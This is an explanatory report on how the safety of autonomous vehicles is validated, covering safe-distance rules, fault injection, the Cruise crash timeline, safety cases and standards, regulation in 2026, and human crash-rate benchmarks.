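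Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, checked this rule in a study funded by Intel, which owned Mobileye. They found that it compares only where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision before then. In an example that ignores response time, the follower is travelling at 30 metres per second and brakes at 9 metres per second squared, while the car in front is travelling at 20 and brakes at 3. The follower needs 50 metres to stop and the car in front needs 67, so the original rule requires no gap. But the follower gets 8.3 metres closer before their speeds match, so it will hit the other car if the gap is smaller than that. The paper adds a calculation for such cases.

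Finding the right numbers to put into the equation was harder than making the correction. Worn brakes, a splash of water or cold tyres can weaken the follower's braking. The car in front may have better tyres than expected, or may hit a fallen boulder and stop faster than any brakes could stop it. If the follower is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 g, the safe gap in the example grows from 40.5 metres to 695 metres. A car that always left that much room would be useless on a dry road.

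A formal proof does not establish these numbers. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that a model based on RSS avoids collisions, but the car must still detect while driving whether the proof applies to its situation.

Koopman and colleagues proposed dividing the operational design domain into many small parts, which they called micro-ODDs. One might cover dry, flat highways and another icy hills. Engineers could use the worst case within each micro-ODD to prove a safe distance for it. The remaining uncertainty would be whether the car had chosen the right micro-ODD.

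The choice can also reflect dangers the car cannot yet detect. If a ball rolls into the street, the car should switch to a much slower setting because a child may follow. This is stricter than judging only how quickly the car brakes once the child appears. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman criticises models that companies use to call crashes unavoidable, because those models leave out the caution the car should have shown beforehand.

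### Starting where driving is easier

Koopman and Wagner's second recommendation was phased deployment, in which a developer starts with a narrow operational design domain and widens it as evidence accumulates. Five types of road, four kinds of weather, three levels of light and four speed ranges make 240 combinations. A service limited to two types of road and two speed ranges, in dry daylight, leaves engineers only four to specify and test, though each still includes pedestrians, roadworks and emergency vehicles.

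Micro-ODDs would let a company phase in speed as well as territory. Koopman and colleagues suggest that cars might at first stay below 20 kilometres an hour in a wide range of conditions, because at that speed they can stop quickly and are less likely to kill a pedestrian. Engineers would then validate faster driving in one set of conditions after another.

The car also has to detect when conditions move outside these limits. For example, it could measure fog by checking how far away its sensors can still detect mapped lampposts and signs. A car at 45 mph that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 44 metres to stop. If it can detect the lampposts only within 30 metres, it must slow to 36 mph or less, and stop somewhere safe if visibility keeps falling. This check requires an accurate map, but the software doesn't have to recognise fog.

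Koopman and colleagues also want the car to anticipate changes, for example by slowing before a bridge in near-freezing weather. It might brake gently now and then to measure its grip on the road. They warn that separate micro-ODDs are useful only if the car can distinguish between them.

In July 2026, Zoox recalled 105 vehicles. The company reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that their software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes. Zoox could exclude smoke from its operational design domain, but its vehicles could still encounter it because a building can catch fire on any street they serve.

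### Breaking the car on purpose

The third recommendation was fault injection, in which testers deliberately corrupt part of the system and watch how the rest responds. They can do this at several levels.

| Where testers inject the fault | Example | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Cover a camera or turn it slightly out of line | Whether the car notices that its view is unreliable |
| Data between software modules | Freeze an image, delay it or insert an impossible speed | Whether the receiving module rejects bad data |
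| Computer or power supply | Change a bit in memory or disconnect a battery | Whether the backup takes over in time |
| Planned path | Replace a safe path with one into oncoming traffic | Whether the monitor blocks it |

Fault injection lets testers create in an afternoon faults that might take years to occur on the road. If testers send the monitor 3,000 dangerous paths and it blocks them all, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 paths of that kind. If the driving software plans such a path once in 10,000 miles, the monitor will let one through less than once in 10 million miles. Showing this by ordinary driving would take 30 million miles.

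The result applies only to faults like the ones injected. Tests in clear weather don't show what happens when fog both causes the planner's mistake and blinds the monitor. A successful test also doesn't show how often a fault will occur. A failed test is easier to interpret because it reveals a weakness engineers can fix, although they still have to judge whether the fault could really happen.

### When pulling over caused the harm

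The design also relies on the assumption that the failover mission makes people safer. In the Cruise crash of 2 October 2023, pulling over put the pedestrian in more danger. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence of events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, using the reports of Cruise's outside investigators. Times in the table are in seconds from the robotaxi's impact with the pedestrian.

| Time | What happened |
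|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman entered the crosswalk against the signal. The robotaxi predicted that she would clear its lane in time and kept accelerating |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in the next lane, in front of a human-driven Nissan |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph. The robotaxi had been tracking both, but its software did not consider that they might collide |
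| −0.78 | She entered the robotaxi's lane 21.5 feet ahead. Braking at once would have avoided her |
| −0.41 | The robotaxi's collision checker predicted an impact |
| −0.25 | The software sent commands to steer and brake |
| 0 | The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph and misread the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | It stopped |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
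| Within 5 | Remote staff connected while the car was still moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggered a fault response, and the car began to slow |
| 8.8 | It stopped for good after dragging her 20 feet |

The software had lost track of the woman as a pedestrian, but the collision checker detected "occupied space" and treated it as a possible person. Its warning came more than a third of a second after she entered the lane, and braking had slowed the car by only half a mile per hour when it hit her.

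After stopping, the car did not act on the possibility that it had just run over someone. The woman's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software did not recognise them. The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so a monitor that checked only for broken components would not have detected a problem.

A much simpler check limited the harm. The wheel was slipping because the woman's body resisted the car's movement. The software did not identify the cause, but it detected that the car was not moving properly and ended a manoeuvre that could have continued for up to 100 feet.

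Koopman concluded that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath it. He thought a brief wait for a remote assistant was justified even if the car blocked the road. He suspected that complaints about stranded robotaxis had led Cruise to make its cars pull over immediately.

Hanselaar and colleagues point out that stopping is not always safe, for example in the fast lane of a highway. The failover mission therefore has to depend on what has just happened and what surrounds the car. This makes the backup harder to keep simple, because it needs some of the perception and judgement that may have just failed in the main system.

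### What companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Zoox reported a related weakness 19 months after the Cruise crash. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the company said that a stopped or very slow vehicle might lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive on. If a collision had put the person there, Zoox said, a separate system would detect the impact and alert its remote staff. That backup is useful, but it protects the person only if the car stays still until someone has looked.

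Zoox now describes a design close to what Koopman and Wagner recommended. In its safety framework, Zoox (2026) says a collision checker uses its own perception and algorithms to assess the main system's planned path, and can intervene. The company injects faults into software and hardware. It also analyses how the vehicle reaches a safe state after a fault, and tests new software in cars with human drivers before clearing it for driverless use. But the checker does use some machine learning. A job notice, Zoox's *Software Engineer* (2026), describes a collision avoidance system that combines interpretable geometric methods with deep learning.

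Waymo has moved further from the simple monitor. Its validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, but Waymo describes the layer as AI-based, with techniques that include reinforcement learning. These techniques may let the layer judge complicated situations that short rules would handle badly. However, engineers also face some of the same problems in validating the layer as in validating the driving software.

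Waymo calls the layer independent. However, Waymo wrote in its 2025 account that its foundation model produces both the paths and "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals, one error could produce a dangerous path and also make it look safe. Waymo did not explain in either post whether the layer has its own perception.

The chipmaker NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end AI system with a conventional system for perception and planning that it describes as safety-certified. It offers the combination for uses from driver assistance to Level 4. Mercedes-Benz sells it in the CLA, where NVIDIA says the conventional system adds redundancy and "safety guardrails". But a driver must supervise the CLA, so the car's record cannot show whether the conventional system could manage a failover mission alone.

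Tesla is relying on cameras alone, according to Axios, so it cannot use lidar or radar to make its perception channels more independent. It could still use separate cameras and software, but glare or dirt might affect several cameras at once.

Neither Zoox's framework nor Waymo's two posts give rates for missed dangers, false alarms or failures shared with the main system, so outsiders cannot replace the assumed 1 per cent in the independence calculation with a measured figure for either company.

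## What would a convincing safety case contain?

A developer needs a safety case to explain why its test results, such as those from injecting faults into a monitor or driving millions of miles, mean that the car is safe. The safety case makes a claim about the car, presents evidence, and gives an argument that connects the two. Koopman and Widen quote the definition in UL 4600, which requires the argument to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A safety case for taxis in Phoenix therefore does not cover the same cars in a Minnesota winter.

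### A small case about one behaviour

Nobody can test the claim that "the vehicle yields to pedestrians in crosswalks at night" until the developer defines its terms. The developer might restrict "at night" to streets with speed limits up to 35 mph and no heavy rain, and define "yields" as slowing or stopping early enough that the pedestrian does not have to change pace.

A car at 35 mph that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 28 metres to stop. The developer adds a margin, requires the car to detect pedestrians 45 metres away, and divides the main claim into five smaller ones. The test results below are invented.

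| Smaller claim | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The written rule for yielding is right | Engineers compared it with traffic law and with recordings of people crossing at night | People may cross in ways the recordings do not contain |
| The car detects pedestrians 45 metres away | It did so in all of 3,000 recorded encounters | The people recorded may differ from those on the street, for example in clothing or use of wheelchairs |
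| The car recognises when someone is about to cross | It responded correctly in 100,000 simulated crossings | Simulated people may be more predictable than real ones |
| The car can stop within 30 metres | It did so on a test track, wet and dry | Cars in service may have worn tyres or brakes |
| The car yields on real streets | A supervised fleet completed 6,000 night crossings without a failure | The car could still fail once in 2,000 crossings |

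More evidence of the same kind would not close most of these gaps. Another 3,000 encounters from the same recordings would reduce the statistical uncertainty about detection but would probably leave out the same kinds of people.

The developer also has to argue that the five smaller claims together establish the main one. Here they do not, because none of them shows that the car can identify where the crosswalks are. Paint wears away, and in most US states the law recognises a crosswalk at an ordinary intersection even if nobody has painted one. A car that does not account for this may predict that the pedestrian will wait. Safety engineers call a reason why an argument might fail a "defeater". A reviewer can find this one because the developer has written the argument down. It would be much harder to notice in five separate test reports that all recorded passes.

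### Giving each test its own job

In *Toward a framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2018) proposed that more realistic tests should check the assumptions and simplifications of less realistic ones. This is a better use of a real car than the common practice of simulating many situations, repeating a sample of them on the road, and taking agreement as confirmation. They also separated five goals that a single road test tends to mix together. The examples in the table apply these goals to the crosswalk case.

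| What engineers need to validate | Question about the crosswalk | Where they could look for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Must the car yield to someone waiting at the kerb? | Traffic law and observation of real streets |
| The model of the environment | Does the simulator include headlight glare on wet asphalt? | Track tests and road recordings |
| Correct driving | Does the car yield when conditions match the model? | Simulation |
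| Robustness | Does it still yield with a dirty camera or a delayed message? | Fault injection |
| The set of test scenarios | Do the tests include the crossings that happen in service? | Road driving |

Simulation is the cheapest way to try thousands of variations, including ones too dangerous to stage. Its residual risk, which remains even after the tests have gone well, is that the simulator leaves out something important. A track test uses real cameras, tyres and darkness, so it can expose some of those omissions. But engineers choose what happens on the track, and a dummy on a rail does not hesitate or turn back as a pedestrian might. Road tests add real people, but they include few rare events and cover only the weather and streets the fleet happens to encounter.

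With this division of labour, a road test can fail even if the car drives perfectly. Suppose 40 of the 6,000 night crossings were of kinds missing from the developer's list of scenarios. The car yielded every time, but the list is incomplete, so the simulation results based on it deserve less confidence.

Koopman and Wagner also wanted evidence that could prove the claim false. Suppose the car fails one time in 20 when a person in dark clothes steps out from behind a van, and this happens in one crossing in 1,000. The 6,000 ordinary crossings would include about six such cases, and the car would have a 74 per cent chance of handling all six without failing. If testers staged the situation 100 times on a track, they would have a better than 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

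A car can also pass a test for the wrong reason. If it slows at every crosswalk after dark, it may yield to a pedestrian it never detected, and then fail to yield to one who crosses further along the street. Koopman and Wagner therefore recommended adding "observability points", where engineers can check what the system has detected before it acts. At the crosswalk, they would want a record showing that the car detected the person and predicted the crossing before it braked. Such checks are difficult with end-to-end models, which is one reason Koopman distrusts them.

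### How engineers check a simulator

Engineers validate a simulator by recreating real tests in it and comparing the results. They need to compare measurements such as detection distance, as well as whether the car passed. Suppose the simulated car detects a dummy in dark clothes at 45 metres, but the real car on the track detects it at only 30. At 35 mph both cars stop in time, so both pass. At 40 mph the car needs 36 metres to stop, so the simulated car would still pass but the real one would hit the dummy. Comparing the detection distances from the 35 mph tests would reveal the simulator's error before anyone relied on its 40 mph result.

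A simulator that matches the track results on dry nights may still be inaccurate in rain, so engineers have to repeat the comparison for each condition in which they want to use the simulated results.

Developers use simulators to estimate total risk, and rare conditions can contribute the most to it. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes the usual method. Engineers multiply how often each kind of scenario occurs by the chance of a crash and by the harm the crash would cause, then add up the results across the operational design domain. The next table shows this calculation for three kinds of night crossing, again with invented numbers.

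| Night crossing | Encounters per million miles | Simulated chance of a collision | Chance that a collision causes serious injury | Serious injuries per billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in plain view | 2,000 | 1 in 10 million | 20% | 0.04 |
| Pedestrian emerges from behind a van | 50 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.05 |
| Dark clothing in rain | 5 | 1 in 5,000 | 40% | 0.40 |

The least common crossing accounts for four-fifths of the estimated risk. If the simulator makes dark clothing too easy to see in rain, and the true chance of a collision is 1 in 500, the total rises from about 0.5 serious injuries per billion miles to 4.1. This is an eightfold increase, although such crossings occur only five times per million miles. A simulator can therefore match reality in more than 99 per cent of crossings and still produce an estimate that is far too low.

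### What ISO 21448 and UL 4600 ask for

ISO 21448 covers both gaps in the specification and technology that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. It calls a circumstance that exposes either weakness a triggering condition. In the crosswalk case, one could be an oncoming car's headlights hiding a pedestrian from the camera.

Under the standard, developers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Engineers reduce the known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the car drives. They also search for unknown hazards and address each one they find in the same way. They continue until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable.

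It is hard to know when to stop looking for hazards, because nobody can count those that remain unknown. The rate at which new ones are found gives an estimate, as with the two fleets in the heavy tail example. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) warned that with a heavy tail, a developer might not be able to afford to find enough hazards before launch. They welcomed the addition of in-service monitoring to the 2019 version of ISO 21448, but wanted a clearer explanation of how much a launch decision could rely on that monitoring.

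UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle and the argument for its safety. Its long lists of prompts, which are topics the developer has to consider, help prevent omissions like the missing crosswalk claim. It also covers more kinds of loss than ISO 26262, including property damage, environmental damage, and injury to animals.

According to Koopman and Widen, carmakers usually judge hazards one at a time and call the vehicle safe if no single hazard presents an unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add up the risks. A car with 1,000 independent hazards, each causing one death per 10 billion miles, might look excellent in such an analysis, but together the hazards would cause one death every 10 million miles, about nine times the American human rate. UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the risks.

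UL 4600 deliberately leaves many choices to the developer. It does not prescribe a design, a set number of test miles, a format for the safety case, or a maximum risk. The developer defines what "safe" means for its vehicle and then has to show that the vehicle meets that definition. This lets the standard apply to technology that nobody had invented when Koopman drafted it. But a company could also write a careful argument for a weak claim, so a reader needs to examine the definition of "safe" before the evidence.

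### Checking the assumptions after launch

Some assumptions in a safety case will turn out to be false, and others will become false later, for example when a city changes its street lamps or a supplier changes a camera. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators to detect these false assumptions. Each indicator measures something the case depends on while the vehicles are in service, so a bad reading shows which part of the argument needs attention.

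Suppose the crosswalk case assumes that the car detects a pedestrian late no more than once in 10,000 night crossings. A fleet that meets 50,000 such crossings a week should then average at most five late detections a week. If it has 15 in one week, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, because 15 or more would occur by chance only about once in 4,400 weeks. The developer has learned this without anyone being hit, whereas a count of injured pedestrians might not reveal the problem for years.

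This indicator can miss people the car never detects, because the log may contain no detection for engineers to trace back from. If the car does detect a person at 15 metres, engineers can look back through the recording and find that the person was visible at 45. To find the people the car missed entirely, they need another method, such as having people review a random sample of video or running a more powerful detector on it afterwards.

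Werling and colleagues at BMW monitor for mistakes by the car and for differences between the real environment and the one they modelled. If pedestrians start stepping out from behind vans twice as often as the model assumes, the risk from that kind of crossing doubles even though the car performs exactly as before.

### Deciding to launch with incomplete evidence

Developers are supposed to resolve the remaining uncertainty before they put cars into service, but they can resolve much of it only afterward. In their 2020 paper, Koopman and Wagner proposed "positive trust balance" to address this problem. They started from positive risk balance, the goal that the cars should cause no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles. A developer cannot prove before launch that it has met this goal, so they asked what would justify trusting the developer enough to begin service.

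They illustrated the uncertainty with an extensive test programme. A developer collects 100 million miles of road recordings, uses them to build 10 billion miles of simulation, and checks the simulation with 10 million miles of road tests, and nothing goes wrong. If there are 50 kinds of dangerous event that each happen once per 100 million miles, the recordings have a 37 per cent chance of missing any given kind, so about 18 kinds will be missing from the simulation, however long it runs. Together those 18 will happen once every 5.4 million miles. If one in ten of them is fatal, the cars will cause a death every 54 million miles, compared with about 92 million for human drivers.

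Koopman and Wagner's approach has four parts:

- The developer does as much analysis, simulation and testing as is practicable, and the results support an expectation that the car will be safe enough.
- The engineering follows established standards wherever they exist. A company can't use the immaturity of machine learning as an excuse for careless work on the brakes.
- After launch the developer investigates every incident and near miss, and fixes the causes without waiting for crashes to form a pattern.
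- The company has a safety culture strong enough that it will actually do these things when they are expensive.

Starting with a small fleet limits the harm if the developer's estimate of the death rate is wrong. Suppose the best estimate is one death per 200 million miles, but the evidence also fits a rate as high as one per 50 million. A hundred cars driving as much as Waymo's would cover about 7 million miles a year, so even at the higher rate they would cause a death about once in seven years. Such a fleet drives too few miles to measure the death rate, so the developer has to learn from near misses and expand the fleet only as they confirm the original estimate.

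Koopman and Wagner considered a developer who does not know exactly how safe its cars are on the first day, unlike the developer RAND assumed in its well-known 2017 argument for launching early. Traditional safety engineering assumes that the first vehicle sold is already safe enough for its whole life. Koopman and Wagner were willing to accept less certainty than that at launch, but in exchange they demanded much more afterwards. They also ruled out launching a poor product on the promise of later updates.

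A safety case that relies on feedback depends on repairs that last. Waymo's monitoring quickly found failures involving school buses and closed freeway lanes, but its repairs did not hold. Such a safety case therefore needs a claim that repairs are effective, with the rate at which old failures return as its indicator. If that rate is high, a growing list of completed fixes is not evidence that the vehicles are getting safer.

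### How Waymo builds its case

Waymo has published more about its method than about its results. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) describe *Building a Credible Case for Safety* as a methods paper rather than the safety case itself. It explains how the company structures its argument. For each method of evaluating the car, Waymo sets an acceptance criterion, then argues that the criterion is reasonable and that the method gives credible evidence that the car meets it.

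Waymo's example is collision avoidance testing. Across groups of scenarios in which someone else creates the danger, the car must do at least as well as a simulated human driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Waymo writes the argument in a table with columns for context, argument and evidence, and adds columns for limitations and counter-arguments. Under counter-arguments, the writers must name alternatives and explain why they rejected them. The limitations here are that the method does not test situations the car itself creates and that its evidence is weaker for the most severe crashes.

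Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before releasing a new version. The criteria include collision avoidance, cybersecurity, obedience to traffic rules, and how often cars get stranded or block others. One compares the predicted collision rate with a human benchmark, using both real events and simulations of how near misses might have ended. Another covers high-severity risks, including the rate at which engineers discover new dangerous scenarios. This rate is close to what one would need to measure to tell whether Koopman's heavy tail exists.

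An expert responsible for each method reports on the new version, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to release it. The board can limit the risk of a release it approves by leaving denser fog out of the operational design domain, releasing the software to a few cars at a time, capping the fleet's total mileage, or allowing fewer miles in a city where there is less evidence. This resembles Koopman and Wagner's proposal to tie approval to exposure and follow it with monitoring.

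The paper does not give the numerical targets for any of the twelve criteria. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators need to agree on minimum benchmarks, but should first settle which measurements to use. They also write that nobody can yet combine all the sources of risk into a single number, so Waymo weighs the criteria with expert judgment. That may accurately describe the state of the art, but it falls short of the total that UL 4600 recommends. With this approach, two competent boards could look at the same twelve reports and reach different decisions.

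Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed policy documents and interviewed staff to check that Waymo followed its own procedures. They found that the programme met an industry consortium's guidance and ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. They also spent several days observing the remote assistance operation.

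The audit is useful evidence that the process exists in practice and not only in Waymo's papers. But as Waymo describes it, TÜV SÜD examined how the company manages its safety case and did not judge for itself whether the cars are safe. In the same month, Waymo was updating its fleet because cars had been driving past stopped school buses.

### Can a safety case fool its authors?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of safety cases. According to the 2023 paper by Favarò and colleagues, she objects that people arguing that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. They often write the argument after the design is finished, when changing it would be expensive. Drawing the case as a tree of separate claims can make the bias worse, because each branch may look sound while their interaction creates a danger. In the crosswalk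 example, the car could pass the tests for detection at 45 metres and braking within 30, but still hit someone because a busy computer delayed the message from the detection system to the brakes.

A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise that misses real dangers. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded that the safety case had missed the danger that caused the fire, and that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" had undermined the work.

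Waymo accepts that Leveson's criticism may apply to its own tables, and added the limitations and counter-argument columns in response. Certified safety experts write its case, describing methods they did not develop. The methods' owners then check the text for accuracy, and another reviewer checks it for bias. However, all of them work for Waymo, which benefits from a launch. Favarò and colleagues also concede that a well-made argument does not imply a good driving system.

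Koopman's remedy is to test the safety case against facts that its writers do not control. A safety performance indicator can contradict a claim regardless of what they believe, provided the company set the limit in advance and acts when the fleet crosses it. Waymo has some record of doing so. According to the 2025 paper, single events have blocked entire deployments and restricted active ones.

Publishing the safety case would be a stronger check. When Waymo's cars were found to slow for flooded lanes on fast roads without stopping, outsiders could not tell what was wrong with the argument. The case might have contained no claim about deep water, a claim backed by poor evidence, or a claim about fast roads based on sound evidence from slow ones. Each flaw would need a different correction, and regulators and other developers could learn from it if they could read the case.

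### What the law requires in December 2026

| Jurisdiction | Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Vehicle safety standards and defect law | No approval of driving software before launch and no required safety case |
| California | State permits | A company needs permission before it carries passengers without a driver |
| European Union | Regulation 2022/1426 | In force. The vehicle needs type approval |
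| United Kingdom | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, but the authorisation scheme still needs detailed rules |
| UN, 1998 Agreement | Global Technical Regulation | Adopted in June 2026. It requires a safety case once a country writes it into national law |
| UN, 1958 Agreement | Draft Regulation 185 | Not yet in force. It relies on a safety case and type approval |

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal standards, which mostly test conventional equipment. NHTSA can then act against a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. A vehicle that does not meet the standards, for example because it has no steering wheel, needs an exemption. Zoox has obtained one, and Techdirt reported in September 2026 that NHTSA was investigating Tesla's Cybercab, which had not gone through that process. The administration was developing requirements for how driverless vehicles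 behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Waymo proposed in 2021 that federal rules begin by having each manufacturer certify its own detailed safety case.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for driverless cars and can restrict them, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving. To run a passenger service, a company also needs authority from the state's Public Utilities Commission, and Waymo has it.

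In Europe the manufacturer has to persuade an authority first. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the procedure for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, explains in *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function* that an applicant for a small production series needs a certificate for its safety management system, the organisation and procedures by which it controls risk. Britain has chosen prior authorisation too, but the law firm Shoosmiths notes in its 2026 summary, *UN automated driving regulation*, that the government still has to write the secondary legislation.

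The two UN texts come closest to what Koopman has asked for. In March, Japan's delegate told the UN's vehicle forum that both rely more on the safety case, the safety management system and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests (session report in GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026). The texts, which the forum adopted in June, will also require manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

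Neither text binds an American robotaxi company yet. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that countries in the 1998 Agreement, including the United States, are expected to begin adopting all or part of the global regulation, or to explain in writing why they can't. Regulation 185 is for countries in the separate 1958 Agreement. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

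The new UN rules require a car to drive at least as well as a competent human. Existing European rules also use human driving as the baseline but differ in how they define it. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found that the EU regulation ties its risk criteria to the system's operational design domain, while UN Regulation 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping, does not. Under the EU approach, the crash rate of motorway drivers would be the wrong standard for a taxi that stays on city streets.

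## Which human driver is the right comparison?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driverless fleet has 2.5 crashes per million miles. The average for all cars in the same city is 4.0, so the fleet's crash rate is 37.5 per cent lower than average. But sober drivers of new cars have 2.0 crashes per million miles on the same roads, so the fleet's rate is 25 per cent higher than theirs.

Now suppose that sober drivers of new cars cover half the city's miles at 2.0 crashes per million, and everyone else covers the other half at 6.0, which gives the average of 4.0. Crashes per million miles would rise from 2.0 to 2.5 on trips where driverless cars replace the first group, and fall from 6.0 to 2.5 where they replace the second. Comparing driverless cars with the average therefore gives the correct change in crashes only if they replace a typical mix of trips. The comparison also can't show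 whether the computer drives better than a competent person would in the same car.

### How researchers build a benchmark

A human benchmark is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, took the crashes from police reports and the miles from highway agencies' estimates, all for 2022. Driverless taxis carried the public only on ordinary streets at the time, so the researchers excluded freeways as far as the data allowed. They also excluded heavy vehicles and motorcycles, and calculated the rates separately for each county.

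| Passenger vehicles on surface streets, 2022 | United States | Maricopa County (Phoenix) | San Francisco | Los Angeles County |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In police-reported crashes, per million miles | 4.10 | 4.31 | 5.86 | 3.39 |
| In crashes with a reported injury, per million miles | 1.21 | 1.24 | 3.98 | 1.54 |
| In crashes that set off an airbag, per million miles | 0.97 | 1.32 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| In fatal crashes, per billion miles | 18.0 | 24.2 | 39.5 | 23.5 |

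The comparison depends heavily on where the human drivers are. A San Francisco fleet's rate of 1.21 injury crashes per million miles would equal the national average but be 70 per cent below the local average.

The type of road also matters. The same national data imply about 1.3 crashed vehicles per million miles on interstates, a third of the rate on other roads. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times that on its safest. Adjusting for road type can remove most of an apparent advantage. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* examines a claim that the more automated of two groups of cars had a 43 per cent lower crash rate. The difference shrank to 10 per cent once the researchers adjusted for how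 much each group used freeways.

The 2022 benchmarks don't adjust for weather, time of day or traffic density, because the public mileage data don't record them. A taxi that works downtown on Saturday nights may face more danger than the county average, which would make the benchmark too strict. Later work is more detailed. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) gives separate rates for freeways and surface streets in several urban areas. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) covers fatal crashes in the 50 most populous US urban areas, including how they vary by road and time.

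All the researchers behind the 2022 benchmarks worked for Waymo, and most of their adjustments raise the estimated human crash rate, which makes Waymo look safer by comparison. But they used public data and explained each step, so a critic can repeat the calculation.

### Crashes, crashed vehicles and deaths

Scanlon and colleagues use a town of six cars to explain a common mistake. Each car drives 2,000 miles in a year. Two of them collide with each other, and a third runs off the road and hits a fixed object. The town has two crashes in 12,000 miles, or one per 6,000 miles. But three cars crash, so a driver there crashes once per 4,000 miles on average.

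A driverless fleet's crash rate is based on how often its own cars crash, so the human rate must also be based on crashed vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.86 crashes, or 3.29 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look 78 per cent worse if it were compared with the rate for crashes. Scanlon and colleagues found this error in several published studies.

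Deaths per mile is a third unit. In 2021, 42,939 people died on American roads, or 1.37 per 100 million miles. The fatal crashes involved 61,332 vehicles, or 1.96 per 100 million miles. Scanlon and colleagues say that Kalra and Paddock's RAND calculation used the death rate when it should have used the vehicle rate. With the 2021 figures, the zero-death formula gives 219 million miles for deaths and 153 million for vehicles in fatal crashes, so using the death rate makes the test longer than necessary.

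Crash rates can mislead when a company reports them as miles per crash instead of crashes per mile. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves a fleet's crash rate, but going from 750,000 to a million, the same gain in miles, cuts it by only a quarter. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *RAVE checklist*, therefore recommend reporting crashes per mile. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, and the checklist contains 15 recommendations for comparing driverless fleets with human drivers.

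### Old cars and impaired drivers

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls it unfair to compare a new robotaxi, full of safety equipment and driving in benign conditions, with an average for human driving that includes 20-year-old cars, impaired drivers and dangerous weather.

He and Widen call one possible result a "risk subsidy". Suppose driverless cars cause 10 per cent fewer deaths, but the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The driving software could still be worse than a person driving the same car. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis of a driver-supervised automation feature that suggests this can happen. Early users' cars had an estimated 11 per cent more crashes with the feature on than off, yet still crashed much less often than the average American car.

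Comparing Waymo with drivers of newer cars reduces its measured advantage only slightly. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 86 and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars. These figures imply that the newest cars had about 14 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 20 per cent fewer injury claims than the average car. A correction of that size matters more when a fleet's advantage is smaller. For the invented fleet, a 14 per cent correction would lower the benchmark from 4.0 to about 3.4 and the advantage from 37.5 to 27 per cent.

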